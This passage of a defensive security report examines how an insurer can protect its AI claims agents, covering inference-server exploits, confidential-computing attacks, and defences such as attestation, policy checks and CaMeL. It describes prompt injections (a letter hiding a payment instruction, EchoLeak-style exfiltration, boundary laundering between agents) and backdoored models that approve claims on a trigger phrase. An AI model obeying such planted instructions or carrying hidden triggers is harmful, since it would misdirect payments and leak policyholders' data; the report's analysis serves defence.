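A third of these files would still expose at least one detail. A description without a name can also identify someone, for example by giving the place and date of a crash reported in the local news. But removing too much makes the answer worse. For example, the model can't apply an age limit if the software deletes the date of birth instead of replacing it with an age.

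The insurer's software should also remove links and images from the model's output before it restores the real values. Otherwise, in an attack like EchoLeak, the model would write placeholders into an image's address and the software would replace them with the real names.

### Routing sensitive requests to a local model

The insurer can also send sensitive requests to a model on its own servers and the rest to the cloud. If a classifier makes this choice, it will send some sensitive requests to the cloud and some ordinary ones to the local model. Suppose the insurer has 10,000 requests a day and 500 contain medical data. A classifier that catches 95% of these sends 25 medical requests to the cloud every day. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,500, the local model has to handle 1,425 requests, almost three times as many as necessary. Requests handled locally may get poorer answers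 if the local model is weaker.

A rule based on where the data came from is more reliable than a guess about its content. The harness can keep a request local whenever it includes a passage from the medical files, without interpreting the text. It then has to keep the rest of the conversation local, because every later call would send the passage again. The rule misses a diagnosis that a policyholder types into the general claim form, so the insurer might use a classifier for free text and the rule for everything else.

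### Retention limits

Some data will still go to the cloud, and a retention limit determines how long it stays there. If the provider keeps 10,000 prompts a day for 30 days, a thief who breaks into the logs can read 300,000 of them, compared with 10,000 under a one-day limit. The limit has no effect on leaks while the model is answering. The insurer usually has to rely on the contract to ensure that the provider deletes the data.

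The provider's limit also doesn't cover the insurer's own copies. The gateway and the harness may log the same prompts, and an agent may have copied part of an answer into the claim file. Deleting all these copies quickly would make an attack harder to investigate, because staff would need the prompt to find the email that carried the instructions. The insurer could keep full prompts on its own servers for a few weeks, accessible only to investigators, and keep only the document identifiers and times for longer.

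## Is it safer to run the model on one's own servers?

The insurer could avoid several of these leaks by running the records agent's model itself. The doctor's letter would never reach a model provider, so no provider could log it, and no encrypted answer would cross the internet for an observer to measure. The insurer would decide how long to keep prompts and who may read them. It could also test a new version of the model before switching and put the model on a network with no route to the internet.

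In exchange, the insurer takes on work that a provider would otherwise do. Its staff have to install security updates promptly, control who can call the model, isolate the model's machine from other systems, and check model files before loading them.

### What an inference server does

Most of this work concerns the inference server, the program that runs the model. It loads the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) into the memory of graphics processors, receives prompts over the network, and returns the answers. Widely used inference servers include vLLM, SGLang, Ollama and Nvidia's Triton. An inference server has to hold prompts in readable form and often serves many agents at once, so one break-in can expose all their prompts as well as the weights.

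*Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, a 2025 report by the cloud-security firm Wiz, adds that an intruder could change the model's answers or attack other systems from the server. Changed answers would be particularly hard for the insurer to detect. If the server returns a false answer that a policy covers some damage, the agents act on it, and a filter that checks documents for malicious sentences finds none.

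The attack on Triton needed no login and combined two small flaws.

1. The attacker sends an oversized request. Triton's error message reveals the name of a private memory area that two of its processes use to exchange data.
2. Triton lets clients name a shared memory area for large inputs, which saves sending them over the network. It doesn't check whose area it is, so the attacker gives the private one's name.
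3. The attacker can now read and alter the data in that area, which could lead to control of the whole server.

Wiz withheld the details of the third step, so outsiders can't judge how reliably it works. The firm reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and Nvidia released fixes 81 days later, on 4 August. Until then, neither a cloud provider nor an insurer running the model on its own servers had an official patch to install.

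### One mistake in many inference servers

Large models often run across several processes or machines that send each other messages. In November 2025 the security firm Oligo reported that several inference servers accepted such messages without a login and decoded them with pickle, a Python format that can contain code that runs during decoding. Anyone who could reach the right port could therefore run code on the server. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ, after the messaging library ZeroMQ.

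Oligo's researchers first noticed the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. They then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server, because developers had copied files between projects. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Meta, vLLM, Nvidia and Modular fixed their software between October 2024 and June 2025. When Oligo published its findings, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve had none.

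In October 2026, the same mistake turned up in LMCache, a program that stores intermediate results to speed up servers such as vLLM. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), the software company JFrog disclosed the flaw before a fixed version existed. LMCache's separate cache server accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but administrators who copy the project's example set-up for clusters open it to the network.

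A firewall reduces the danger, but any machine that can still connect to the server can run code on it. At the insurer, that might include a machine whose agent has a shell tool and reads letters from strangers. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) lists another critical flaw that requires no login. It was published on 26 November and affects the part of llama.cpp that lets several machines share a model's calculations. Staff who run such software have to watch for these announcements all year.

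### The NEAR AI break-in

On 8 November 2026, an attacker used a flaw in SGLang to break into NEAR AI, a company that sells access to models. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how the attacker ran code on one inference server and moved from there into other systems. The attacker downloaded the account details of about 100 users and took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents on an older service. Logs also exposed two customers' access keys.

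The attacker could have read any request the server was processing that day, including those in a confidential mode, which runs in a hardware-protected area that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The hardware protection didn't help because SGLang and the attacker's code were both running inside the protected area.

NEAR AI installed a fix on its own servers and reported the flaw to the SGLang project. Two days after the break-in, The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) noted that NEAR AI had not named the affected versions or said whether the project had released a fix. It is therefore unclear whether the attacker used a remnant of ShadowMQ. An insurer running SGLang at the time would have known about a dangerous flaw but not whether its own version had it.

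The case also shows that using a provider is not necessarily safer. NEAR AI ran the same open-source program that an insurer hosting its own model might choose, and one break-in there exposed many customers.

### From a container to the whole machine

Administrators usually run an inference server in a container, which packages a program with its files and isolates it from other programs on the machine. Containers on the same machine share its operating system, so they isolate programs less strongly than virtual machines, which each run their own operating system.

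Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw (CVE-2025-23266) that removed the separation between containers and their host machine. Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors, runs a helper program with full privileges on the host whenever a container starts. The helper accepted settings from the container, including one that tells a program to load extra code. An attacker could build a container that used this setting to make the helper run malicious code from inside it, with full control of the host.

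The flaw was most dangerous at cloud providers that run different customers' containers on the same machine, since one customer could have read the others' data and models. An insurer that hosts its own model doesn't share machines with other customers. But the attack works even on a server that isn't open to the internet if an employee downloads and starts a malicious container. Nvidia fixed the flaw in July 2025. That month, the flaw's entry in MITRE's public catalogue of vulnerabilities listed no known exploitation.

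Wiz recommends at least one barrier stronger than a container, such as a virtual machine. The insurer could give the inference server its own virtual machine, or its own hardware, with no access to the payment system. The records agent would send the server passages to interpret, so the server would not need a password for the customer database.

### Servers open to the internet

Some people who run their own models leave them open to everyone. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, requires no login. By default it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting makes it reachable from the internet.

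Estimates of how many such servers exist vary widely. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 Ollama servers, found over 293 days using Censys, a company that scans the internet. That total includes every server seen at any point, and 36% appeared only once. About 23,000 persistent servers accounted for most of the observations. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) puts the number at about 300,000 but gives no method.

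In September 2025, Cisco's researchers found 1,139 Ollama servers on Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. The blogger insecurestack repeated the query in April 2026 for *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* and found more than 25,000, partly because Shodan had become better at recognising them. In the most recent scan, on 10 November 2026, the security firm Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers, according to Cornelißen's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* ("Open Ollama servers often bear strangers' traces", 2026).

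These figures can't show a trend because each scan counted differently. A probably better guide to the trend is Censys (2026), which reports that exposed AI infrastructure of all kinds grew by 63% in nine months. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports another broad scan, by the company Mysterium VPN, in which only 2% of 36,769 exposed AI services required a login at the web level. None of the scans measured how often companies make this mistake. In SentinelOne's data, 56% of the servers were on telecom networks of the kind that also serve homes.

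More than 48% of the servers in SentinelOne's scan advertised tool calling, which only means that the installed model can write tool requests. SentinelOne considers the combination of tools, missing logins and internet exposure the most severe risk it found, but the danger depends on whether the exposed service runs the tools itself. Ollama returns each request to the program that sent the prompt, and that program runs the tool, so an outsider who queries a server running only Ollama would gain no access to the owner's tools. A complete agent does run tools itself, but the scan didn't count exposed agents separately.

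Strangers find open servers quickly. The fraud-detection company Vectoral put 14 decoys online that imitated Ollama, vLLM and the gateway program LiteLLM. Lenhard (2026) reports in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* that the first malicious request arrived within five hours. The decoys received 426,832 requests in four weeks, but about three quarters were only for details such as the list of models, and requests for generated text came from only about 6% of the addresses. Of the real servers in Rapid7's scan, 54.8% had signs of outside access in their model lists, such as models loaded from an unnamed internet address.

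*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed AI systems, including LiteLLM gateways, in which intruders collected credentials and mined cryptocurrency at the owner's expense.

### What a downloaded model can contain

An insurer that hosts its own model usually downloads one that someone else trained. It may also download an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a model for a task such as reading medical letters. Many older model files use the pickle format, so opening one can run any code its author included. Newer formats such as safetensors and GGUF are meant to hold only data.

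An attacker can exploit the program that reads a file even if the file contains only data. Cyera found that Ollama did not check the size a GGUF file declared for its contents. An attacker could upload a small file that declared a large size, and Ollama would read past its end into neighbouring memory, which might contain other users' prompts and access keys. Ollama then saved what it had read in a new model, which the attacker could have it send to an outside server. The attack took three requests and required no login. Versions before 0.17.1 have the flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026).

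The weights can also contain planted behaviour. Someone could train a model to read claims normally but approve any claim that contains a certain rare phrase. A malware scanner would find nothing, because the file holds only numbers. Ordinary tests would miss the behaviour unless they included the phrase.

An experiment published in October 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed how little planted text this can take. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included malicious documents. With 250 of these documents, models of every size produced gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. With 100, the attack did not work reliably. Producing gibberish is much simpler than approving false claims,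 which may take a different number of documents. But the experiment imitated an outsider who slips text into someone else's training data, whereas a dishonest publisher of a model or adapter controls all the training data.

The insurer can refuse pickle files, download models only from the original publisher, and compare each file's checksum with the published one. A matching checksum proves that nobody changed the file after publication, but not that the publisher is honest or that the training data was clean. A provider's model could also contain planted behaviour, but the provider chooses that model and is responsible for checking it.

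A model can also change after installation. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a Windows set-up in which Ollama accepted commands without a login. A malicious web page could trick the browser into treating the local Ollama server as part of the page's own site, and then give the model lasting instructions. The insurer should also restrict who can replace or edit a model, and repeat the checksum comparison regularly.

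### Three threats to the insurer

Whether the insurer should host its own model depends on which threat worries it most.

| Threat | Provider's model | Own server, well maintained | Own server, open and unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| A curious provider | Can read prompts, within the limits of contract and technology | Receives no prompts | Receives no prompts |
| An outside intruder | Has to break into the provider or steal the insurer's key | Has to enter the insurer's network first | Can connect directly |
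| A hostile document | Can mislead the model | Can mislead the model | Can mislead the model |

Self-hosting clearly helps against a provider that might read the insurer's data, as long as the insurer sends every sensitive request to its own model. If the local server is overloaded and the software automatically switches to a cloud model, the doctor's letter still goes to an outside provider.

Whether self-hosting is safer against outside intruders depends largely on how fast the insurer patches. Suppose developers announce six critical flaws a year in the software it uses. A provider that patches within two days is open to publicly known attacks for at most 12 days a year. An insurer that patches once a month takes 15 days on average to fix each flaw, which adds up to 90 days a year if the periods don't overlap. But each of those days is less dangerous on a closed internal network than on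 a server that accepts requests from the public, and a provider with many customers is a more attractive target. Self-hosting could therefore be safer for an insurer with a competent operations team, but probably not for one that neglects the server after installing it.

Self-hosting does little against prompt injections like the other driver's letter, because they work on local models too. A local model may resist them better or worse than the provider's, but that depends on the model, not on where it runs. An attack like EchoLeak could also work with a local model, because the data left through the employee's own software. Disconnecting the inference server from the internet wouldn't prevent that or keep the payment agent from sending 1,800 euros to the wrong account.

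## Can hardware keep a cloud provider from reading the data?

An insurer without the staff to run its own model can still try to stop its cloud provider from reading the doctor's letter. Some cloud servers have processors that encrypt a customer's data in memory and are designed to keep it hidden even from the people who operate the machine. Engineers call this confidential computing.

### Why a model needs readable text

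A model processes a prompt by multiplying numbers that represent its words. If those numbers are encrypted in the ordinary way, multiplying them gives meaningless results. Special forms of encryption allow such calculations, but they are far too slow for everyday use with large models.

An ordinary server decrypts the prompt before processing it. Asad and Grunseid explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) that the prompt, the answer and the model's weights then sit unencrypted in the machine's memory and travel unencrypted between its chips. The host's operating system can read them, as can the hypervisor (the program that divides one machine into several virtual machines) and anyone with physical access and the right equipment.

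A trusted execution environment is an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the system, including the hypervisor. On current servers it usually holds a whole virtual machine (VM), called a confidential VM. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the VM's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and decrypts data only inside the chip. Recent Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) extend the protected area when started in a confidential mode. They encrypt their links to the processor and, in the newest generation, to each other.

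The inference server inside the VM still sees the letter in full, so the insurer needs to know which software is running there.

### Attestation, step by step

In attestation, the hardware provides signed evidence of what software it has loaded. For example, the insurer's records agent might need to ask a cloud model about the doctor's letter.

1. Measurement. When the confidential VM starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. Any change to the inference server changes the fingerprint.
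2. Signature. The processor puts the fingerprint in a report, together with a public key that the VM has just created, and signs it with a key that leads back to the chip maker. The GPU signs a report of its own.
3. Verification. The records agent's harness checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with a list of versions the insurer accepts. Ordinary code does this, so an injected instruction can't talk the model out of it.
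4. Key release. If everything matches, the insurer's key server sends the VM a secret key, encrypted so that only this VM can open it.
5. Encrypted request. The harness encrypts the question and the letter with the secret key. The VM decrypts them, runs the model and encrypts the answer.

An outside gateway can forward such a request but not read it, so the insurer has to do any redaction or content check before the fifth step.

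The list of accepted software versions is harder to get right than the cryptography. If the provider publishes only fingerprints, the insurer can tell that the software hasn't changed but not what it does, so a server that copies every prompt into an unprotected log would still have a valid fingerprint.

Tying the report to the connection is also difficult. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an ordinary encrypted connection. Because the protocol checks which software is running but not where the server is, an attacker can divert the connection so that the client checks a genuine server's report but encrypts its data to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the report to the connection, and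 none prevented this attack. The flaw affects systems including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

### What outsiders can inspect in current services

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* introduced a service in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone, which originally ran only on Apple's own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes its extension to Google's data centres, using Nvidia GPUs, Intel TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Apple says it will publish all the program files for inspection and give researchers tools and access to live machines in a research mode. It also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service. For components that could leak user data, attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so one stolen signing key shouldn't be enough to forge it. Apple was still phasing in these protections during a summer preview.

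Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review of the original service, noted that attestation gives users limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. The second vendor reduces that problem in Google's data centres, but users still depend on outside researchers to notice if Apple approves harmful software.

Google's equivalent runs its Gemini models on the company's own AI chips. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the surrounding services run in AMD confidential VMs, while the AI chips are part of a "hardened" platform that Google considers comparable to a trusted execution environment. Outside companies operate relays that hide users' network addresses, which makes it harder to single out one person's requests.

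Outsiders could inspect less of Google's service at its launch in November 2025. The security firm NCC Group had audited it, and Google published fingerprints of its server programs in a ledger. Researchers can use these fingerprints to detect a changed program, but not to read its code. Google planned to let experts examine the attestation evidence in a later release.

Both services power the companies' own consumer features, so the insurer would more likely rent a confidential machine and install a model on it. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested one such offering from Google Cloud, which pairs an Intel TDX processor with one Nvidia H100 GPU. The insurer could inspect everything it installed on such a machine, but its policyholders could inspect only what it published. The insurer would also be responsible for patching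 the inference server, as it would on its own premises.

### How much speed it costs

Measured slowdowns range from nothing to more than a third.

| Model | Hardware and software | Workload | Loss of throughput | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | One H100 | 10 requests a second | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One H100 | 5 requests a second | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
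| Qwen3-8B | One B200, standard software | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen2.5-72B | One B200, adapted software | 1 to 32 requests at once, 256-token answers | None measurable | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | Four B200s, adapted software | 32 requests at once, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |

Wang and colleagues, who work for Mozilla's Anonym, report the first two losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower, confidential speed. Those percentages measure the extra capacity a customer would need to make up the loss. The wait for the first word of an answer grew by 21.8% for the smaller model and 27.8% for the larger one.

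The B200 is a newer GPU than the H100, but software explains most of the spread in the B200 results. Confidential mode hardly slows the calculations themselves. It makes each command from the processor to the GPU take about 12 microseconds longer, and Asad and Grunseid found that the inference server vLLM sends about 185 commands for each step in which it generates text. The added time per step is

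185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

With a nine-billion-parameter model, a step took 4.5 milliseconds without protection. An extra 2.2 milliseconds per step should therefore cause a loss of 2.2/(4.5 + 2.2), or 33%, which almost exactly matches the measured loss. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. Qwen3-8B slowed down for a related reason. The standard software could no longer copy results from the GPU while the next step was running.

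Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so they have an interest in reporting a low figure, though they also publish the bad results. Other studies broadly agree with them. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured losses of 4% to 8% on H100s, which shrank as the server handled more requests together and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same trend on the H200 with an eight-billion-parameter model.

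The insurer's records agent sends long passages and gets short answers, which can increase the loss. In a test with 256-token answers and MiniMax-M2.7 spread over four GPUs, the loss rose from 9.0% with 4,000 tokens of input to 14.5% with 32,000, because the GPUs had to exchange more encrypted data. With a different model, divided among eight GPUs in a way that needs less exchange, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9%. The insurer would have to measure the loss on its own set-up before budgeting for it.

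### The physical attacks of 2025

Most of a server's memory sits in modules outside the processor. In 2025 several teams attacked the connection between the processor and these modules with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

Battering RAM, from the universities of Leuven and Birmingham, used a board that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. It worked with DDR4, an older type of memory, and could undermine attestation and plant backdoors in protected programs. The researchers thought an attacker might get access through rogue cloud employees, law enforcement or tampering during shipping, among other ways, according to SecurityWeek.

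*TEE.fail*, published that October, extended the attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the operating system. The security expert and blogger Schneier, in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes three minutes.

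The board records only encrypted traffic, but the same data written to the same place in memory always produces the same ciphertext. When the processor's attestation software signs a report, it repeatedly looks up entries in a table, and the secret key determines which ones. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of each entry, watched which entries the software fetched and worked out the key without decrypting the memory.

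They took Intel's attestation key from a fully updated machine this way. With that key, they could sign a valid report for a computer with no protection. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own. The insurer's harness would have accepted both reports and sent the doctor's letter to a machine whose owner could read it. On AMD's newest processors, they recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential VM.

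AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update.

Both companies had documented this limit before the attacks. It still weakens the case for protection from the cloud provider, because the provider's technicians have physical access to the machines. For an insurer that rents from a large cloud, the greater danger may be a key stolen from someone else's server. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a machine is in a known data centre, or accepting only listed processors. Either measure would make a key from a hobbyist's machine much less useful, but the insurer would again be relying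 on the provider's physical security.

### New attacks in 2026

In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented a stronger interposer, built from $159 worth of parts. It makes a memory module silently discard new data, so the processor keeps reading the old data. The old data still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot detect that it is out of date. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that this is the first interposer to interfere with DDR5 traffic rather than only observe it.

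On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to stop trusted firmware from clearing a table that controls access to memory. Their prepared entries stayed in the table and gave their own VM access to any part of the machine. They could then switch a victim's VM into debug mode, copy its memory in readable form and restore the original settings. Each attempt to switch the mode had a 50% chance of success. They also gave a malicious VM the fingerprint of a trusted one. A stricter optional mode blocks the attack on the victim's VM, but not the false fingerprint. The attacker needs control of the host's software and one short visit to the machine to install the board.

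*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's first SEV-SNP processors using only software, with no interposer. AMD ties those keys to the firmware version so that an outdated machine can't pass as an updated one, but someone with the root secret can bypass this protection.

*Mior* (2026), by a team at ETH Zurich, interferes with the start-up of AMD processors. A security processor on the chip normally records in a table who may use each part of memory. The researchers diverted this data to a graphics card they controlled. Start-up finished without an error, but part of the real table stayed empty. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers could then read and change a confidential VM's memory in all 1,000 attempts, and in a separate test they forged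 its attestation. An attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, as a cloud provider does. The team tested a single AMD Zen 5 processor and considers two earlier generations potentially affected.

*SKYFALL*, published at about the same time, reads data that a confidential VM leaves behind in the processor's cache. It recovered a disk-encryption key, although the test VM had been modified to pause at the right moment.

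AMD is fixing both flaws, unlike those behind the physical attacks. Its chip-level updates are dated 12 August, and it planned to give server makers the remaining firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. The insurer's harness should therefore also check the firmware version in each attestation report and refuse machines without the fixes.

Confidential computing still makes it much harder for a support engineer, or an intruder who has only the provider's ordinary administrator tools, to read the data. Based on the evidence as of 2026, it does not reliably stop a determined provider or a government that can compel the provider to help.

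### What the hardware does not check

Even flawless hardware would protect the other driver's letter, with its hidden payment instruction, in the same way as the doctor's. The VM would decrypt the letter, the model might follow the instruction, and the answer would return encrypted. If the payment agent is allowed to pay any account, the hardware does not restrict it.

The attested software can also have flaws, as it did in the NEAR AI break-in. A fingerprint taken at start-up doesn't change when someone breaks in later, so a client that checked it would not have detected the break-in. Frequent restarts help a little, and Apple regularly replaces the shared inference software partly for this reason. But the insurer still has to remove vulnerable versions from its accepted list as soon as it hears of a flaw.

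Packet sizes and timings can still reveal the topic of a conversation. The customer also has to trust the chip maker, which designs the processor and certifies the keys that sign the reports. Requiring separate reports from Intel and Nvidia doesn't remove that dependence, since each company vouches only for its own chip.

### Attestation between agents

If the repair firm's agent also ran in a confidential VM, the two companies' agents could attest to each other before exchanging anything, as Google's servers do inside Private AI Compute. Google controls every server there and knows which fingerprints to expect, whereas the insurer and the repair firm would have to agree on which fingerprints to accept.

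The insurer would learn more from attestation than from a workload identity. A workload identity depends on the repair firm's own administrators, whereas attestation would reveal if someone at the firm had replaced the program. Attestation could also support a promise about data. If an auditor had confirmed that a certain version of the repair agent deletes photographs after each quote and keeps no logs, the insurer could insist on that version and rely less on the contract.

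The insurer can verify only what the fingerprint covers. If the harness loads its prompt and tools from a database after start-up, the fingerprint doesn't cover them. If the harness sends the photographs to an outside model, that model's server needs its own attestation. Each software update also needs a new review, which may be too much for a small repair firm.

Attestation could not prove that the quote is fair, that the firm may claim the money, or that nobody has misled the agent. An agent's fingerprint stays the same after it reads a hidden instruction about a new bank account.

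## What limits and repairs the damage once an agent is compromised?

The insurer therefore has to plan for an agent that runs the right software, holds valid credentials and still carries out an attacker's instructions. The many defences against this are hard to compare because they act on different things at different times. Yang and colleagues suggest five questions about any defence. The table shows the answers for a filter that scans uploaded letters for hidden instructions.

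| Question | Answer for the letter filter |
|---|---|
| Which path to which harm does it block? | The path from an uploaded letter to a false payment. The repair firm's quotes arrive by another path |
| What information does it have? | The text of the letter, but not what the agents later do with it |
| What can it change, and when? | It can reject a letter before any agent reads it |
| What has to stay trustworthy? | The scanning model, and the software that sends it every letter |
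| What can the insurer repair if it fails? | The filter is no help here, since a letter it misses goes into the claim file |

A defence that blocks one step does not protect the system if the attacker can cause the same harm by another route, such as the repair firm's quote. Asking the first question prevents the common mistake of overlooking these routes.

### Judging text or restricting actions

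Some defences, such as classifiers that look for attacks, depend on a model's judgement. The Frontier Model Forum describes these as probabilistic controls, which lower an attacker's success rate but can't guarantee that an attack will fail. Deterministic controls are fixed rules that ordinary software enforces outside the model, such as a list of accounts that may receive money. An attacker who rewords a message until the classifier misses it still can't get money sent to an account that isn't on the list.

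*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) compared its own system, Argus, with two defences that only change the prompt. Argus enforces rules in the operating system, where it can block an agent's action whatever text led to it. The tests used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and 97.3% of attacks succeeded when it had no protection. Argus's success rate at stopping attacks was more than 15 times that of either prompt defence, so neither can have stopped more than about 7% of them. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with Argus as with the prompt defences.

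### A test with four agents

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, measured separately whether an attack gets past an agent's judgement and whether it leads to a harmful action. They connected four agents in a line using LangGraph, a toolkit for building multi-agent systems. A Supervisor passes each task along in a fixed order, a Researcher retrieves documents, a Validator approves or rejects the task, and an Executor acts on a database of 1,000 email headers from the former energy company Enron. Only the Researcher and the Validator use a language model. Of the 60 tasks, 36 were legitimate and 24 were unsafe.

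Before acting, the Executor can require both a signed token that works once and only for that task, and permission from a "policy oracle", a program that looks up whether the action is allowed on the data in question. The oracle never reads the retrieved documents, so their text can't influence its decisions.

Safin and colleagues used two attacks. In the first, called memory poisoning, they replaced the Validator, rather than tricking it, with a routine that approves everything and holds the key for signing tokens. In the second, called agent hijacking, the Researcher retrieves a document that falsely claims someone has already reviewed and approved the task.

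A new measure, the Judgment Bypass Rate, is the share of attacked unsafe tasks in which the attack got past the Validator's review. The Unsafe Action Rate is the share of unsafe tasks that the Executor carried out.

| Attack | Token and policy check | Judgment Bypass Rate | Unsafe Action Rate | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced Validator | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Replaced Validator | On | 100% | 0% | 0% |
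| Forged approval | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| Forged approval, with an Observer | On | 4.2% | 0% | 7.4% |

The results for the replaced Validator follow almost entirely from the set-up. A routine that approves everything will approve every unsafe task, and a policy that matches the researchers' labels will block every one. Safin and colleagues repeated the test with a policy written without the labels, but it matched the labels on all 60 tasks, so it could hardly give a different result. The two measures are still useful together, because a test that counted only harmful actions would give a perfect score to a system whose reviewer no longer checked anything.

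The study also tested the two parts of the check separately against the replaced Validator, in a single run of the 60 tasks. The policy check alone stopped every unsafe action, while the token alone stopped none, because the attacker could sign valid tokens. A token may still stop an attacker who doesn't have the key, but the study did not test that. The insurer therefore still needs to check a properly signed payment order against the policy limit and the register of accounts.

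The Validator never accepted the forged approval, but the forgery led it to reject about half of the legitimate tasks too. The token and policy check can't have caused the drop in rejections from 59.3% to 49.1%, since they can only block more tasks. Safin and colleagues attribute the drop to variation in the Validator's judgement.

They then added an Observer, another call to the same model, which deletes claims of prior approval before the Validator reads the text. Over three runs, the number of legitimate tasks blocked fell from 53 to 8 out of 108. The change also led the Validator to approve 3 of 72 unsafe tasks, but the policy check stopped all three. The forged approvals were blatant, and the Observer would probably miss some written to sound like ordinary case notes. An insurer could use such a filter to avoid blocking legitimate insurance claims, provided that a fixed rule still prevents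 improper payments.

### CaMeL

A policy check before payment covers only the last step. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant to stop outside text from changing an agent's plan in the first place. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain the method for a single agent. If one agent handled the insurer's whole claim, it would work like this:

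1. A claims handler asks the agent to check the cover for a damaged door, get a quote, and pay a contracted repairer if the policy covers the damage.
2. A planning model reads this request, but nothing from outside, and writes a short program with those steps.
3. The program fetches the other driver's letter and stores it in a variable. The planning model never reads the contents.
4. A second model, which has no tools, reads the letter and extracts the date and the damage. The hidden payment instruction may fool this model, but all it can do is return a false value.
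5. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It records where each value came from and checks the insurer's rules before every tool call.

The letter can't add a payment, because no model that reads it can change the program. It can still influence which planned steps the program takes. If the program pays whenever the letter gives a recent date, a false recent date triggers the payment. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and CaMeL does not prevent it.

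The protection can fail when several agents each run CaMeL separately. In a demonstration with GPT-5.2, a user asked an orchestrator to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator's planning model never received this instruction, but its program pasted the summary, including the instruction, into a message to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model received the instruction and added the email to its plan. At the insurer, the driver's letter could reach the payment agent's planning model in the same way.

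Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering." They prove that if agents can pass on what their tools return, then in any hierarchy of two or more agents with access to outside data, some user request will put that data into another agent's instructions.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of named values. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool. For example, the payment agent's planning model would read "pay the repairer the quoted amount", and the amount would travel separately as a named value.

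The test used MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents, with 949 attack runs for each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded with CaMeL in each agent, and none succeeded with multi-CaMeL. The difference between the two defenses is only about nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs. The attacks were also fairly weak, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any protection. The demonstration and the proof are better evidence for multi-CaMeL than this small difference.

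The cost in completed tasks is much easier to see. The table shows how many ordinary tasks each model completed when nobody was attacking.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
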